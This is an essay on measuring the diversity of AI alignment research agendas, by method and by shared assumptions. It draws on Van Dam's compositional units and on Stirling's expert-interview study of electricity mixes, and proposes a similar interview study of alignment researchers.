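Inoculation prompting and steering are the most similar pair of agendas by assumptions, even though they are among the most different by method. Adding the two assumptions missing from the website's list would raise the distance between their assumptions only to 0.15, so they would still be the closest pair on that measure.

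Whether a field appears to be narrowing can depend on whether its agendas are compared by method or by assumptions. Suppose a small field divides its effort equally between deception evals and scheming evals, then abandons both for an equal split between inoculation prompting and steering. Its similarity-adjusted effective number of agendas rises from 1 to 1.5 by method but falls from 1.2 to 1 by assumptions.

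These distances are rough because they depend on how assumptions are counted. Sparse coding and reverse engineering share two of four assumptions here, but splitting one of the shared assumptions into three would make that four of six and bring the agendas closer. Deriving distances from the text of papers would avoid having to list assumptions, but similar wording is only a proxy for similar ideas and a poor guide to what has to be true for the work to succeed.

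### One false assumption, several failures

Even perfect distances between every pair of agendas may not show how the whole set overlaps. Van Dam raised this objection with an example of three industries that each employ three occupations. All three industries could share a single occupation, or each pair could share a different one. Either way, any two industries have one occupation in common out of the five they employ between them, so D is 4/15, and no measure that uses only pairwise distances can distinguish the two cases.

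The same thing can happen with assumptions. Consider two sets of three agendas, where each agenda needs both of its assumptions to be true.

| | Agenda 1 | Agenda 2 | Agenda 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | W and p | W and q | W and r |
| Second set | X and Y | Y and Z | X and Z |

In both sets, every pair shares one assumption out of three, so every distance is 2/3. With equal shares of effort, D is 0.22 and the similarity-adjusted effective number is 1.8 for both sets. But if W is false, all three agendas in the first set fail. In the second set, no single false assumption makes all three fail. If X is false, for example, agenda 2 survives.

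Suppose every assumption has the same chance f of being false, independently of the others. All three agendas in the first set fail if W is false, or if W is true and p, q and r are all false. All three in the second set fail if at least two of X, Y and Z are false. The chances are:

First set: f + (1 − f)f³

Second set: 3f² − 2f³

When f is 20%, the first set has a 20.6% chance of failing completely and the second a 10.4% chance. The difference between the formulas simplifies to f(1 − f)³, which is positive for every f between 0 and 1, so the first set is always more likely to fail completely. Yet each agenda has the same chance of failing in both sets, and the expected number of successes is also the same.

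The result depends on W being as doubtful as the other assumptions. If W had only a 1% chance of being false and the rest still had 20%, the first set would have less than a 2% chance of failing completely, making it much safer than the second. All alignment research assumes, for example, that people will still be able to train AI systems, but sharing this assumption hardly matters because few people doubt it. A search for joint failures should focus on assumptions that are both widely shared and open to serious doubt.

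For that purpose, one could report the largest share of effort that a single false assumption would undercut. This share is 100% in the first set and 67% in the second. It can be estimated roughly for the 2025 review. Arb Research gives a list of assumptions for iterative alignment, and its website repeats that list for inoculation prompting and steering. Together, the three account for about 3% of the listed outputs but about a fifth of the estimated FTEs, because iterative alignment employs so many people. However, a false assumption might weaken some of this work without making it useless.

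### Van Dam's alternative

Van Dam proposes comparing the features of the whole set with the features of its members. In the example above, the types are agendas and the features are assumptions. His measure, the number of compositional units, is:

effective number of features in the whole set / average effective number of features within a type

Both effective numbers are calculated with q = 1. Three equally sized agendas would give a result of 3 if they shared no assumptions and 1 if they shared all of them.

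In the first set, each agenda has two equally important assumptions, so the denominator is 2. W has a third of the set's total weight and p, q and r have a sixth each, which gives an effective number of 3.53 and a result of 3.53 / 2, or 1.77 compositional units. In the second set, X, Y and Z have a third each, so the result is 3 / 2, or 1.5.

This measure does distinguish the two sets, but it rates the first as more diverse even though the first is more likely to fail completely. Van Dam's example has the same order, with 2.08 units when all three industries share one occupation and 1.89 when each pair shares a different one. He argues that a collection with more diverse features is itself more diverse. That makes sense for someone who values a large stock of ideas, since the first set contains four assumptions and the second only three, but it gives the wrong ranking for someone who wants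 a hedge. His objection to pairwise distances still stands, but his alternative does not measure joint failure.

The number of compositional units can show a narrowing that ordinary counts miss. Van Dam applied this measure to American census data from 1850 to 2010, with industries as the types and their occupations as the features. The effective number of industries rose from about 10 in 1850 to about 80 in 1960, then fell somewhat. The number of compositional units fell from about 10 in 1850 to about 4 in 2000, because industries came to employ more similar mixes of occupations. The same could happen in alignment research if new agendas kept appearing but all relied on the same few techniques.

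The measure can also be written as the product of variety, balance and disparity, so an analyst could see which of the three had changed. Both sets of agendas have a variety of 3 and a balance of 1, so they differ only in disparity, which is 0.59 for one and 0.5 for the other.

The drawback is that someone has to choose and justify the features. Van Dam admits that this can be hard, that the result depends on the choice, and that quantities of this kind are notoriously difficult to estimate from data. He notes that industries might have become more diverse by some feature other than occupation. For alignment, rating how much each of 74 agendas relies on each of 20 assumptions would require 1,480 judgements. That is fewer than the 2,701 pairwise distances between the agendas, but each judgement requires some knowledge of the work.

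### Distances from interviews about electricity

Stirling asked several experts to set the distances and kept their answers separate. For *Electricity System Diversity in the UK and Japan* (2009), Yoshizawa, Stirling and Suzuki interviewed nine specialists in late 2007, four in the UK and five in Japan. The specialists included academics, energy executives, heads of research institutes and a government councillor. Each interview lasted one to three hours.

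The interviewees began with a common list of ways to generate electricity and could add their own. They chose the criteria for judging the options, and the number ranged from 5 to 14. Cost and environmental impact were common choices, and some people added the risk of nuclear proliferation or how quickly an option could be built. They gave each option a low and a high score on each criterion to express their uncertainty, then weighted the criteria.

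A computer program calculated the distances between options from their scores, so nobody had to state them directly. It treated two options as far apart if their strengths and weaknesses differed. It then calculated the best mix of options at each level of priority for diversity, from none to very high. The interviewees could limit how much any option contributed to the mix, and could add attributes if the distances looked wrong.

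The interviewees disagreed widely about which options were best. With no weight on diversity, the best mix for an executive at a British utility was 95% nuclear power and 5% fuel cells, while the director of a Japanese institute got a mix dominated by renewables. They also disagreed about the distances between options. All the options merged into a single group at a distance of about 0.5 for one British interviewee, but at about 0.25 for another. The British interviewees tended to group hydropower with the renewables, while the scores of three of the Japanese interviewees grouped it with conventional sources.

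All nine interviewees agreed that renewable sources differ from one another at least as much as coal, oil and gas do. Nobody had asked them this question, which makes the agreement more convincing, though nine people are a small sample. Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that official statistics seriously understate the diversity that renewables add when they put all renewables in one category but give each fossil fuel its own. We could use a similar result for alignment research to decide whether "interpretability" or "evals" should count as one category.

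Two Japanese experts were surprised that liquefied natural gas dropped out of the mix when diversity had a high priority, and asked why. They had given it scores similar to oil's, so the calculated distance between the two fuels was small and including both added little diversity. Yoshizawa and colleagues reply that the interviewees' criteria were incomplete and that further attributes would have separated the two fuels, but they did not add any in this pilot study.

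This exposes a weakness in deriving distance from performance. Two options can score equally well on cost and safety yet depend on different suppliers, and that dependence matters in a crisis. The experts' surprise suggests that attributes beyond performance sometimes change the distances a lot, although Yoshizawa and colleagues say they usually make little difference.

The researchers tested how sensitive the results were by changing one British academic's inputs. Coal with carbon capture dropped out of every mix when they used his lowest scores for it, and played a much larger role when they used his highest. Moving all the cost scores together to their low or high ends made little difference, because the order of the options barely changed. Changing the weight on cost mattered more. Coal with carbon capture dominated the mixes that favoured performance when the researchers divided that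 weight by about three, and gas dominated them when they multiplied it by about three.

Even so, Yoshizawa and colleagues report that the interviewees typically differed from one another more than any one person's results changed under such tests. If that holds elsewhere, researchers should spend their time interviewing more people instead of refining one person's scores.

The interviewees' mixes moved closer together on one of their two main disagreements as the weight on diversity increased, though the British and Japanese experts remained apart. Yoshizawa and colleagues take this as some support for the idea that diversity helps people with different values agree. Part of the convergence is automatic, because a high enough weight on diversity spreads anyone's mix over many options.

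### The same procedure for alignment researchers

A study of alignment could interview about twenty people from companies, non-profits, universities and government institutes. It should include theorists, people who train models, and critics of the main agendas, to cover the serious disagreements rather than find an average view. Researchers who rarely use the word "alignment" would also be useful, because they may see differences or similarities that insiders overlook.

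The interviewer would start with perhaps 15 agendas, each with a short neutral description, and 8 assumptions that people are known to disagree about. One might be that models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers, and another that methods tested on today's models will work on much more capable ones. For each agenda and assumption, the interviewee would give a low and a high estimate of how much of the work's value would survive if the assumption were false. That makes 240 numbers, which would take about an hour at 15 seconds each.

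These answers give each agenda a profile, and a program could calculate the distances between agendas from their profiles, as in the electricity study. Unlike in that study, the profiles describe what each agenda depends on rather than how well it performs, so two agendas would not look similar merely because both were promising. The interviewer would ask separately about methods to get a second set of distances.

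Next, the interviewer would show each person their closest and most distant pairs of agendas and ask whether any looked wrong. The interviewee could then add assumptions, as the two Japanese experts might have done for natural gas, and the study would report the distances before and after the change. As a check, the study would also include two differently worded descriptions of the same agenda. If someone placed these far apart, their other distances would be less reliable.

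Interviewees should not see how the distances they assign between agendas affect the field's measured diversity until they have finished. Most would have a research agenda of their own, and they could make it look more valuable to the portfolio by describing it as unlike everything else. Stirling's worry about advocates who invoke diversity to support a favourite option applies here too.

Finally, the researchers would combine each person's distances with the same shares of effort for several years, once with effort measured by outputs and once with it measured by people. They would then have twenty answers to whether the field had narrowed, and could check how many agreed.

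### Whether diversity can still be measured

One objection is that twenty answers are not a measurement. If the diversity of a field depends on whom one asks, perhaps it is not a property of the field, and putting a number on it only makes an opinion look precise. Anyone who disliked a result could get a different one by choosing other distances between agendas.

Stirling and his colleagues propose analysis that is "plural and conditional", meaning that it reports a result for each reasonable perspective along with the assumptions behind it. Within one perspective, the result can be exact. Someone who has fixed the distances for all years has to accept the result that the shares then imply, even if it is unexpected. People can also reach the same conclusion from different distances, as the nine electricity experts did about renewables.

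How much agreement a conclusion needs can be worked out in advance. If pᵢ and pᵢ′ are agenda i's shares in the first and second year, the change in D is:

Σ dᵢⱼ(pᵢ′pⱼ′ − pᵢpⱼ)

The largest possible change in D comes from using the highest distance any interviewee gave for each pair whose combined weight pᵢpⱼ rose, and the lowest for each pair whose combined weight fell. If that change is negative, D fell under every interviewee's distances and under any mixture of them.

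Suppose that, in the invented field used earlier to explain D, the interviewees' distances ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 within interpretability, from 0.5 to 0.9 between interpretability and evaluations, and from 0.8 to 1 between agent foundations and everything else. The change in D would then be at most −0.006, so every interviewee would find that diversity fell, even though their distances differ widely. If one of them put some distances within interpretability at 0.4, the change could be as high as +0.006. Every interviewee might still find a decline, but the ranges would no longer guarantee it.

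The objection still applies when the answers conflict. In the earlier example of a field that moved from evals to inoculation prompting and steering, diversity rose by method and fell by assumptions, and averaging the two would hide that difference. It is more accurate to report that the field gained techniques and lost protection against a shared mistake. A funder who cares mainly about that protection can act on this finding without anyone settling what diversity is.

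Even if a study reports every interviewee's perspective, its organisers still have to judge whom to interview. A panel drawn from a single research community could agree unanimously because its members share an assumption that nobody thought to list. An absurd answer could also make the ranges of scores too wide to support any conclusion, so interviewees should have to give reasons for their scores, and the organisers should publish those reasons with the results.
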